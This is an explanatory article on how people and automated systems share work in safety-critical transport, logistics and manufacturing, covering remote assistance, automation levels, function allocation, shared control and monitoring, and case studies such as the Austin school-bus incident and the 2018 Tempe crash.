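# Human-AI cooperation in safety-critical transport, logistics and manufacturing

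## What it means for a person to remain part of an automated system

In human-AI cooperation in transport, logistics and manufacturing, people share work with automated systems that can drive, lift, route or advise largely on their own. People still watch these systems, take over from them, answer their queries, work beside them and decide whether to follow their recommendations. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) defines an industry as safety-critical when a failure can kill or seriously injure people, harm the environment or damage plant and property. An automated system's human interface consists of the points at which a person can observe, inform, direct or stop it, and the person's role at each point.

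Most of the interface between a person and an automated system is visible in a freight yard. Suppose a driverless truck is hauling a loaded trailer toward a dock when its sensors detect a pallet and a forklift across the lane. The planning software finds no path that its rules allow, so the truck stops. A person in an office, who may be across the yard or in another city, receives a camera image and a question about whether the truck can pass on the left. The person sees that the forklift is empty and the left side is clear, and selects "bypass from left". The truck then computes its own path around the pallet and drives on.

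The details of that scene are invented, but the setting is real. Guthrie (2026), in *Venti expands driverless logistics operations to major U.S. rail yards*, covers one company's move into American rail terminals. Another company, ISEE AI, runs more than 20 autonomous yard trucks at customers' sites, according to FreightWaves' *How private yards became autonomous trucking's most promising frontier*. ISEE AI began on the highway between Dallas and Houston and had switched entirely to yards by late 2018. A highway truck has to be fail-operational, meaning it must keep driving safely after something breaks. A truck moving slowly on private ground can be fail-stop, meaning it can simply stop. "We always have an option to stop," ISEE AI's chief executive told FreightWaves. Stopping deals with the danger but leaves the truck standing in the lane, and somebody may have to get it moving again. Girling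 (2024), in *Is human-assisted autonomy the future of yard trucking?*, describes Fernride, a firm that combines self-driving software with remote human operators.

### Five roles

The person in the office is a remote assistant, who gives a driverless vehicle information or advice while the vehicle continues to drive itself. The robotaxi company Waymo organises this work as questions and answers. In Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car that meets an odd arrangement of cones may send a query about which lane they are meant to close. The answers can be very short. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) gives "bypass from left" and "wait" as examples, and notes that issuing such a command takes far less time than steering the vehicle by hand.

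Someone else in the same office may act as a monitor, watching the whole fleet on a screen for trouble that no truck has flagged. If the truck could not get past the pallet by itself, a fallback operator would have to drive it out, either from the cab or by remote driving, which is the direct control of steering, braking or acceleration from a distance. A takeover is the transfer of control to that person, whether the system requests it or the person initiates it.

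The forklift driver is a co-worker, who shares space and tasks with the automated truck. A co-worker may have no screen and no authority over the truck, and is the person it is most likely to hit. The yard planner is a decision-maker advised by AI, who accepts or changes the order of trailer moves that software recommends. Such advice was the most common function of AI in the studies that Bach and colleagues reviewed, though only 13 of the 481 articles they found met their criteria, and their search ended in April 2023.

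One person can switch between several of these roles within a minute, and the equipment they use doesn't reliably show which role they are in. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by what the vehicle does with the incoming signal. The person is assisting if the signal feeds the vehicle's perception or planning, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators. A person holding a steering wheel might therefore only be assisting, if the vehicle treats the wheel's movement as a hint about where the free space is.

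A remote assistant's answer can matter as much as steering. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes an example in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), whose findings are preliminary. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, met a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", which led the car to abandon its correct stop and drive past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and five other vehicles passed the same bus without any such exchange.

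### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe how closely a person is involved in control by referring to a loop, the repeating cycle in which a controller senses, decides and acts. A person in the loop acts in every cycle, as the driver of an ordinary yard truck does. A person on the loop supervises and can intervene. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues, 2024) adds that such a person also sets the goals and limits within which the automation works. A person out of the loop has no effective part in control.

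The meaning of "out of the loop" varies. Flemisch and colleagues apply it to people who have left routine operation but may still help in exceptional situations, which would put most remote assistants out of the loop. The stricter meaning is more useful for safety because it identifies the people nobody should rely on. Under that meaning, a remote assistant is out of the loop while the truck runs normally, in it for one decision when a query arrives, and out again a few seconds later. Someone assigned to monitor the system is also out of the loop if their screen has frozen.

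### What the levels leave to a person

The best-known scale of vehicle automation comes from the standards body SAE International, whose document J3016 sorts driving features into six levels. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) names them No Driving Automation (0), Driver Assistance (1), Partial (2), Conditional (3), High (4) and Full Driving Automation (5). A flow chart for designers from SAE International reaches the level through a chain of questions:

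- Does the feature control steering or speed on a sustained basis? If not, it is Level 0.
- Does it control both? If only one, it is Level 1.
- Does it need the driver's supervision in normal operation? If so, it is Level 2.
- Does it rely on the driver to take over when it is not operating normally? If so, it is Level 3.
- Does it work only within a limited scope? If so, it is Level 4, and otherwise Level 5.

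The limited scope in the last question is the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and areas the designers built the system for.

Metro railways have a separate scale, the grades of automation (GoA), which run from 0 to 4. The table compares the two scales, showing only the person's part in the work. The road entries follow the public summary of the SAE levels in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

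| Scale | Level or grade | What it leaves to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Road (SAE) | 0, 1 and 2 | Drives the whole time; supervises any assistance constantly and steers, brakes or accelerates as needed |
| Road (SAE) | 3 | Drives when the feature requests it |
| Road (SAE) | 4 | No driving while the feature operates, within limited conditions |
| Road (SAE) | 5 | No driving under any conditions |
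| Rail (GoA) | 0 | Drives by sight |
| Rail (GoA) | 1 | Drives, with automatic protection against errors such as excess speed |
| Rail (GoA) | 2 | Sits in the cab, starts the train, watches the track and takes over in a disruption |
| Rail (GoA) | 3 | Travels aboard as an attendant and deals with emergencies; no driver in the cab |
| Rail (GoA) | 4 | No duties aboard; staff in a control centre supervise |

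An SAE level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at Level 2 on one road and Level 0 on the next. The level records the role that the design assigns to a person, whether or not the person performs it. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on, who still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

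Remote assistants do not affect the SAE level, because they do not drive. A robotaxi fleet with many of them and a fleet with hardly any can both be Level 4, which is how Waymo classifies the system in the Austin car. The truck in the yard may have no SAE level, because J3016 covers roadways open to the public, including private campuses that admit the public, and many freight yards admit only people with business there.

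The line between Levels 3 and 4 also depends on the term "minimal risk condition", which is a stable, stopped state that a vehicle reaches to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not continue its trip. At Level 4 the automated system has to reach this state without help, while at Level 3 the driver may have to do it. A Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) essay on J3016 raises the question of whether a halt in a live traffic lane should count. If a minimal risk condition is just the best state that a given system can manage, then any system that can brake to a halt always achieves it, and every Level 3 feature that stops when its driver fails to respond becomes Level 4.

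The essay's remedy is to separate the attainable condition from the expected one, which depends on the road and the rest of the vehicle but not on the weaknesses of the automated system. When a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected. When a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the system can do, but the system has failed because the vehicle could still have reached the shoulder. This distinction seems right, and it matters for the human interface because somebody else has to finish the work when the system falls short of the expected condition. The terminology is still changing, and a proposed amendment of May 2026 to the UN's automated driving rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, uses the term "mitigated risk condition".

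### Oversight and its three aims

Human oversight concerns whether the person makes the system safer, which the levels do not measure because they only define who drives. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate effort by people to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight succeeds if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

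That definition excludes a forklift driver who happens to shout when a truck rolls the wrong way. The driver has prevented an accident, but oversight requires an explicit assignment and training. A remote assistant who sees only the queries that arrive is a doubtful case, because waiting for queries is not monitoring. Gaube and colleagues also count people far from the yard as part of the same oversight, such as a developer who studies a system's behaviour over many tasks and then retrains it, or a compliance officer who enforces a rule.

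They describe three ways in which oversight can be effective, each more demanding than the one before:

- *Handover*: a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. The person needs enough awareness of the situation to do so safely.
- *Error detection*: a person notices that the system is behaving inadequately and decides whether to override it. Here the truck has not stopped and no query has arrived, so the person has to find the problem unprompted.
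- *Synergy*: a person corrects the system when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right, up to the point where the two together perform better than either would alone.

The school bus case shows why synergy is the hardest to achieve. When the car was uncertain, it referred the question to a person, much as a designer would want, but the person made the outcome worse. Even a successful handover can reduce safety if the human reply is poor. Oversight can also be ineffective from the start. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which creates an illusion of control.

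### Hazards, barriers and safety cases

Safety engineers describe the person's intended role in terms of hazards and safety barriers. A hazard is a condition or source of danger that could lead to harm, such as a 20-tonne trailer reversing toward a dock where people work. A safety barrier is a technical or human measure that stops a fault or error from becoming an accident. Examples include an emergency brake and a remote assistant who looks at the image and selects "wait".

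In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why a system should be safe enough for a particular job in a particular place, and backs each step with evidence. If a safety case relies on a person to catch an error, it needs evidence that the person will catch it. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted an international regulation for driverless systems on June 24, 2026. The regulation takes a safety-case approach and requires manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. ISEE AI says it has completed a safety case for its yard trucks and that FEV, an outside assessor, validated it against two standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. FreightWaves also mentions thousands of moves a week with no reported safety incidents. This is encouraging, but the account comes largely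 from the company's executives, and a fleet of about 20 trucks gives limited evidence about rare accidents.

### Three meanings of "permanent"

People who work on these systems sometimes claim that the human interface is permanent. The claim has at least three meanings, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

Saying that a person remains part of an automated system can mean that today's technology needs a person. This claim can be tested by looking at what happens when no person is available. Shi and colleagues report that researchers and practitioners agree that current driving automation cannot handle every traffic situation a human driver can, so driverless services need some way to compensate when a trip exceeds the system's limits.

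It can mean that automated systems will always need a person for technical reasons. That is a much stronger claim, and no list of present failures could establish it. The same paper describes remote operation as a "bridging technology", which implies that it is temporary, and mentions that future designs may use an automated remote operator. A truck could then send its request for help with the pallet to another machine.

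It can also mean that society ought to keep a person in the system, whether or not the machine needs one. The reasons concern accountability, law and the right to make certain judgments. Gaube and colleagues cite Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems, and they include normative judgments about justice and fairness among an overseer's tasks. Someone could hold this view and still accept that the machine would perform better alone. Accident statistics would still matter, since keeping a person might lead to more deaths, but they would not be enough to decide the question.

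In each of these senses, whether people remain part of the system may also differ by role. A Grade 4 metro runs without a driver or an attendant but still has people in its control centre, and a yard that no longer needs remote assistants may still have forklift drivers for decades.

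## Dividing tasks and authority between people and machines

In the example of the yard truck and the pallet, someone had already decided that the truck would compute the path and a person would judge whether the left side was clear. Engineers call this function allocation. Besides assigning tasks, the designer decides who may overrule whom and who is responsible for the result.

### The Fitts list

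The best-known early attempt to divide tasks between people and machines comes from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, which the psychologist Paul Fitts edited and wrote with nine colleagues. They judged people better than the machines of their day at six things: noticing faint light or sound, recognising patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgment. They judged machines better at five: reacting quickly and applying large forces precisely, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once. A designer who followed this list literally would automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to people.

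Parts of the Fitts list are out of date, since a yard truck can now recognise a pallet by itself. De Winter and Dodou (2011) point out in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that Fitts and his colleagues had warned in their report that nobody could foresee what future machines would be able to do.

A more serious criticism concerns what critics call the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a task and leave everything else as it was. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued that automation creates new, often unexpected, human strengths and weaknesses. In the yard, for example, a driver in the cab would have watched the forklift on the way down the lane, but the remote assistant first sees it in a single camera image and has to judge it without that history.

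De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a scientific theory that explains the allocations people have already made. It captures the main pattern, that people automate a function once a machine surpasses them at it. Many of the more detailed models that followed apply only to narrow cases or have support only from laboratories. This is a good defence of the list as an account of past allocations, but it doesn't help much with design, because a designer has to predict what the remaining work will be like for the person who does it.

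### Four functions, four levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each function to a different degree instead of assigning the whole task to either a person or a machine.

The table applies the model to the invented yard truck, with a rough level of automation for each function.

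| Function | Truck running normally | Truck blocked by the pallet |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensors scan the lane (high) | Sensors scan the lane and the truck sends a camera image (high) |
| Analysing it | Software identifies objects and predicts their movement (high) | A person judges that the forklift is empty and the left side is clear (low) |
| Deciding | Software chooses a path and speed (high) | A person selects "bypass from left" (low) |
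| Acting | The truck steers and brakes (high) | The truck computes the bypass and drives it (high) |

Giving the whole truck a single level of automation would hide most of this. The remote assistant's analysis depends entirely on automated sensing, so neither the assistant nor the software can see a worker outside the camera's view. With remote driving, a person would carry out the action but would still depend on that sensing. In the Austin school bus case, the remote assistant supplied only the analysis, and the software decided to drive on.

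To divide decisions between people and computers, designers often use a ten-point scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At the bottom, the computer offers no help. Around the middle, it suggests one option and carries it out if the person approves. One step higher, it gives the person a limited time to veto the option before it acts. At the top, it acts without regard to the person. The middle steps can look almost identical on a screen, but they differ when nobody responds. If a remote assistant has left the desk when a truck proposes to pass a pallet, the truck waits under the approval rule but moves under the veto rule once the time runs out.

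Parasuraman and colleagues advise designers to judge a proposed level of automation first by how it affects a person's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, and then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. For a truck that could crush someone, those secondary criteria may well rule out an option before anyone measures workload.

### Matching responsibility to ability

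A sensible division of tasks can still make impossible demands on a person. In 2012, Flemisch and colleagues called for consistency between capability, authority, control and responsibility. Capability means having the skill and resources, including time, to perceive a situation, choose an action and carry it out. Authority is what the designer or organisation allows a partner, human or machine, to do. Control is the influence a partner actually has on events. Responsibility includes both duty before an event and accountability after it.

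The core of the rule fits on one line:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Human and machine partners should have no more responsibility for a task than authority to control it, and no more authority than ability to control it. This rule only ranks responsibility, authority and ability, because they have no common unit. The partner with more of the actual control should also carry more of the responsibility, which for a machine falls on the people and companies behind it.

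Suppose a yard operator's procedures make a remote monitor responsible for preventing collisions. A truck is moving at 15 km/h, or about 4.2 metres per second, when a worker steps out 6 metres ahead. The video arrives 0.3 seconds late, and the monitor needs 1.5 seconds to notice and respond. In that time the truck travels 7.5 metres, so it reaches the worker before a remote command could start the braking. If the monitor's screen also lacks a stop button, the monitor could not stop the truck even with more time.

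Adding the button would let a person stop the truck, but not in time to protect the worker. Limiting the truck to 5 km/h would cut the distance it travels during the delay to 2.5 metres, leaving 3.5 metres for braking. If the yard needs the higher speed, automatic braking has to protect the worker, and responsibility for that protection belongs with the people who design, test and maintain it.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) describes how the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight control function, MCAS, depended on a single angle-of-attack sensor. The manual did not describe MCAS, and Boeing had not trained pilots to switch to manual override. The pilots were responsible for the flight but lacked knowledge they needed to carry out that responsibility.

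Designers sometimes break the rule knowingly. In HAVEit, a European project that built prototype automated vehicles, the automation could start emergency braking when a driver would react too late. The driver could still override it, despite having little ability to do better in that situation. The designers accepted the inconsistency because the law at the time required that drivers always be able to override the system.

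### Sharing the controls

In the arrangements described so far, one partner acts at a time. In shared control, a person and a computer work on the same control task simultaneously, for example by both applying force to a steering wheel. In *Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations*, Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues treat shared control as one part of cooperative control, which also includes working together on a manoeuvre or a route. By this definition, a remote assistant who selects "bypass from left" cooperates with the truck without sharing its steering.

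H-mode, short for horse mode, is the best-known design of this kind. It grew out of work at NASA's Langley Research Center and takes the relationship between a rider and a horse as its model. A horse can follow a path and avoid a tree by itself, while the rider chooses how firmly to direct it. Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues, in *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, describe a car prototype with three modes:

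- In Tight Rein, the driver steers and the automation helps, for instance by supplying 30% of the necessary steering angle.
- In Loose Rein, the automation handles most of the steering and speed control. The driver keeps hold of the control device and starts manoeuvres with small movements, such as a push to the left for a lane change.
- In Secured Rein, the driver lets go and is temporarily out of the loop. The prototype would allow this only where conditions permit, such as on a specially certified road.

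Sensors measure the driver's grip, so the driver can take more control by gripping tighter or give some up by loosening the grip. If the driver presses the button for Tight Rein, the mode that gives the driver more control, without touching the control device, the automation warns the driver and keeps control until it detects contact. This interlock prevents a control deficit, in which the driver and the automation each leave the driving to the other. The opposite error is a control surplus, in which both try to drive and work against each other. Even with such an interlock, handing over control within a time limit raises further problems.

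The driver and the automation communicate mainly through force. A motor in the steering wheel or side-stick pushes toward the path the automation has computed, and the driver can yield or push back. Unlike a beep, a push indicates a direction, which helps the driver react quickly. As the car nears an obstacle, the prototype gives short ticks, then vibration, then increasing resistance to the driver's input. In an extreme case, it disconnects the driver's input and brakes or swerves by itself.

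Baltzer and colleagues tested the prototype in a driving simulator with 20 people aged 19 to 34. Participants rated Loose Rein the most comfortable division of control, at 6.1 on a seven-point scale. They rated their awareness of the current mode at 5.35, with a standard deviation of 1.93, which suggests that some of them were often unsure which mode they were in. This spread matters more than the average because the system's safety depends on drivers knowing the mode. The ratings are also subjective, so they can't show whether H-mode would prevent crashes.

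Moving between vehicles may add to the confusion. In *From Human Systems Integration to Human Systems Migration*, Flemisch, Ianniello and colleagues (2026) consider shared and cooperative control mature enough for successful designs after about thirty years of growing research, but warn that two cars at the same automation level can behave differently. For example, a driver who switches from radar-based to camera-based cruise control may be surprised in heavy rain. The team had only just begun its project on such changes when it wrote the paper.

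### When the partners disagree

The simplest way to combine two commands is to take a weighted average:

u = a·u_human + (1 − a)·u_machine

Here u is the command that reaches the vehicle, and a is the person's share of control, between 0 and 1. If a = 0.7, the driver commands 4 degrees of steering and the machine commands 2 degrees, the vehicle receives a command of 3.4 degrees. This works well when the driver and the machine are following the same curve and their commands differ only slightly.

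It can fail badly when they choose different manoeuvres. Suppose a yard truck with a driver in the cab is heading straight for a pallet and must move at least 2 metres sideways to clear it. The driver goes for 2.5 metres to the left and the automation for 2.5 metres to the right. Both manoeuvres are safe. If left is negative and u now stands for sideways movement, then

u = −2.5a + 2.5(1 − a) = 2.5 − 5a

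With equal shares, a = 0.5 and u = 0, so the truck drives straight into the pallet. It clears the pallet only if a is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, which gives one partner almost complete control. Averaging is safe only if every command between the two partners' commands is safe, and here the middle ones steer the truck into the pallet.

The driver and the automation therefore have to settle on one manoeuvre before the system blends their steering. Designers call this arbitration, and Altendorf and colleagues compare it to a fast negotiation. In their system, the automation scores each possible manoeuvre. An arbitration unit infers the driver's preference from the direction and strength of the driver's input, then selects the manoeuvre with the most combined support. The automation then plans a path for that manoeuvre alone. If one partner favours left and the other right at a junction, the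 unit may choose either, but it must not choose straight ahead.

Sometimes the driver and the automation have no time to negotiate. If the car is closing fast on a stopped vehicle and the driver cannot react soon enough, the arbitration unit can trigger emergency braking. If the driver has seen the stopped vehicle but the automation has missed it, the driver must be able to intervene at once. Altendorf and colleagues conclude that the arbitration unit needs the ability and authority to make the final decision. This is hard because the unit has to distinguish the two cases using sensors that may be wrong. They had built the system in a simulator and were still running validation experiments.

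### Three requirements an engineer can test

Arbitration resolves conflicts after they arise, but many can be prevented if each partner can follow what the other is doing. In 2014, Matthew Johnson and colleagues built this idea into coactive design, a method that starts from how a person and a machine depend on each other. It has three requirements. Observability means each partner can see the relevant parts of the other's state and knowledge. Predictability means each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means each can influence what the other does.

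These words are easy to put in a specification but hard to check, so an engineer has to turn them into trials with measurable results. The pass marks below are only examples for the yard truck. Real ones would have to be based on the truck's speed, its surroundings and the harm it could do.

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, is a useful starting point for observability. An automated system should keep its user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output, and should report its own failure or degradation. In trials, the engineer could blank the remote assistant's screen at random moments and ask what the truck is doing, why it has stopped and whether any sensor has failed. The interface might pass if assistants answer correctly within three seconds in 95 of 100 trials, including some with a simulated sensor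 fault.

To test predictability, the engineer pauses the scene just after the assistant selects "bypass from left" and asks the assistant to draw the truck's path for the next five seconds. The drawing should match the actual path to within, say, half a metre. Showing the planned path on the screen would probably help, and Altendorf and colleagues recommend displaying the available alternatives too. A person who sees that a manoeuvre is missing may look for the reason and notice a car in the blind spot. The forklift driver has no screen, so the yard needs a separate trial to check whether people on the ground can predict the truck's movement from its lights, sounds and motion.

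To test directability, the assistant issues "wait" at random points during the bypass while the engineer measures how far the truck travels before it stops. The limit might be 2 metres, even with the longest network delay the system tolerates. The truck should also confirm that it has received the command, or report at once that it will not carry it out. People near the truck need a way to stop it that doesn't depend on the office, such as an emergency button on its side.

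### The dispute over levels

Shneiderman rejects the idea of computers as "co-active partners", because he thinks designers should build tools that people operate and take responsibility for. The tests above apply whichever view is right, since a good tool should pass them too.

His criticism of automation levels affects design more directly. A single scale from human control to full automation implies that more automation always means less human control. He finds this assumption in the Sheridan and Verplank scale and in the SAE levels for cars. He proposes two separate axes, one for human control and one for automation. An airbag has high automation and low human control, because nobody has time to approve its release. Riding a bicycle involves high human control and low automation. For complex and poorly understood tasks, he wants designers to aim for high levels of both. He also warns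 against too much human control, and cites as a safeguard an aircraft interlock that blocks reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

Shneiderman is right that more control for the machine needn't mean less for the person in the system as a whole. In the yard truck example, a path preview and a reliable "wait" command give the remote assistant more control, while the truck still does all of its own driving. But there is a trade-off when a person and a machine share one steering wheel at the same moment, because their shares in the blending formula are a and 1 − a.

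Defenders of levels of automation make a fairly modest claim for them. Flemisch and colleagues consider levels very valuable to engineers but not clear enough for users, who experience modes and the changes between them. Even if engineers can build six levels into a vehicle, they might do better to offer three modes, because people confuse modes when there are too many. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argues that simplified and elaborated versions of the underlying trade-off model can answer some of David Kaber's doubts about the usefulness of levels in design.

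Some experimental evidence supports separating the functions. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people performed a simulated control task while the experimenters varied which functions the computer handled and made the automation fail several times. Automating the action improved performance most while the automation worked, but people recovered less well from a failure when the computer had been carrying out the action for them. Fallback operators in a yard that automates all its driving would probably show the same pattern.

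How far such results carry over to a working control room is uncertain. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study complex process control, report that human factors models have been of little use in predicting performance there, and they agree with much of Kaber's criticism. Designers can still use the four functions to list their options and to notice when a design leaves a person with an impossible job. To choose between the options, they need to run trials in which the people who will do the work perform realistic tasks and the automation sometimes fails.

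## Monitoring automation that rarely fails

Suppose the freight yard assigns someone to watch one automated truck on a screen and stop it if it does something dangerous. The truck runs for weeks without a fault. The job consists of five steps, and each becomes harder as faults become rarer.

### Five steps, each weaker with rarity

The monitor first has to look at the right moment. If a fault leads to a collision within 5 seconds and the monitor glances at the truck's image once every 20 seconds, the chance that a glance falls within those 5 seconds is 5/20, or 25%. After some quiet weeks the monitor may glance only once a minute, and the chance drops to about 8%.

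The monitor then compares what the truck is doing with what it should be doing. Unlike a driver in the cab, someone who only watches has to build a picture of the trip deliberately, and has little reason to keep it up to date when nothing ever depends on it.

Next, the monitor has to decide whether a difference is a real deviation. Say the truck wobbles in 90% of runs with a fault, but also in 1% of normal runs. If one run in 100 has a fault, a wobble indicates a fault about 48% of the time. If only one run in 10,000 has a fault, the probability is

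(0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.009

or less than 1%. A monitor who ignores every wobble will be right more than 99 times in 100, and each harmless one strengthens the habit. This happens even if the monitor's eyesight and effort never change.

The last two steps, diagnosing the fault and acting on it, depend on knowledge and skill that the person monitoring may not have used for months.

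### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they do not know how to automate. The operator gets an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks and loses the easy work that would have kept them in practice.

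Operators who mainly monitor lose manual skill first. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot, correct and overshoot again. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may control the process like a beginner. Operators usually take over because something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Those who are out of practice also can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

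Knowledge also fades, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In manually controlled plants, some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to intervene suddenly does not have that time, and takeover times in vehicles are far shorter still.

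Drawing on vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

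Bainbridge's most fundamental objection is that even a perfectly attentive monitor has "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, so the person cannot verify each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

She expected people to remain in automated plants because some operations would cost too much to automate and because the public would not accept high-risk systems without a human component. She also thought that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, might require the most spending on training.

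### Vigilance and complacency

A person monitoring automation can miss a fault because of vigilance decline or automation complacency. In vigilance decline, attention fades with time on the task. In automation complacency, the person checks the system less because it has proved reliable, and often attends to something else instead.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiments on complacency. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation. They tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine detected system malfunctions, though it sometimes missed one. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed constant, at either a low or a high level, for some participants and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

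Among people who had other tasks besides monitoring, some used an automated routine with constant reliability and others used one whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently regardless of the routine's reliability.

That second result limits Bainbridge's claim. People could monitor well for half an hour when they had nothing else to do, so the failures in the first experiment probably came from how participants divided their attention among tasks. Constant reliability also seems to make people check less, since participants kept checking when reliability varied. But half-hour sessions with repeated malfunctions can't show how a yard monitor performs after six months without seeing a fault.

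Other experiments had mixed results. Drivers who spent 40 minutes in a simulator monitoring a partially automated car for hazards detected fewer as time passed and reported high workload and stress. In a simulated air traffic control task, however, people with a computer aid that occasionally failed were not measurably less alert or efficient at detecting conflicts than people without one.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also treats automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, as an overlapping problem of attention.

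### More help in routine work, worse recovery

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues examined whether more automation causes more of these problems, as might be expected. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it did more within a function, or if it also took on later functions such as choosing and carrying out an action.

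Because the experiments measured different things, the team ranked the conditions within each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1. A positive value means performance tended to improve with more automation.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
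| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

In five of the nine experiments on automation breakdowns, people recovered less well with more automation. The team compared this to felling trees, since a taller tree falls farther. On average, people reported somewhat less workload with more automation, though these results were less consistent.

The damage seemed greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In six experiments that included this change, the average tau for recovery was −0.90. That figure may be unreliable, because the published results suggest that only two of the six measured recovery. The advice to keep people partly involved in deciding and acting where recovery matters is still plausible. The meta-analysis found no middle level of automation that avoids the trade-off.

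Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning accept how Onnasch and colleagues selected studies, but think complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones. The result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a working control room or vehicle.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system controlled the car, a modified Volvo, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

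| Time relative to impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s before | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down toward the centre console |
| 5.6 s before | Radar detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s before | Classification changes among unknown object, vehicle and bicycle; no predicted path crosses the car's | Looking down |
| 1.5 s before | Registers an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
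| 1.2 s before | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s before | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s before | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |
| 0.7 s after | Disengaged | Brakes |

The system detected the woman in time but never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

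Uber deliberately included the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary braking. During the pause, the software verified the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the pause began. If, after that second, the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system would slow the vehicle only gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

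By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, immediate full braking 1.2 seconds before impact might not have prevented the collision, but it would have cut the impact speed to far below the actual 39 mph. The car was then doing 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police estimated that it could brake there at an average of 0.92 g, which would stop it in about 21 metres, plus the distance it covered before the brakes took hold.

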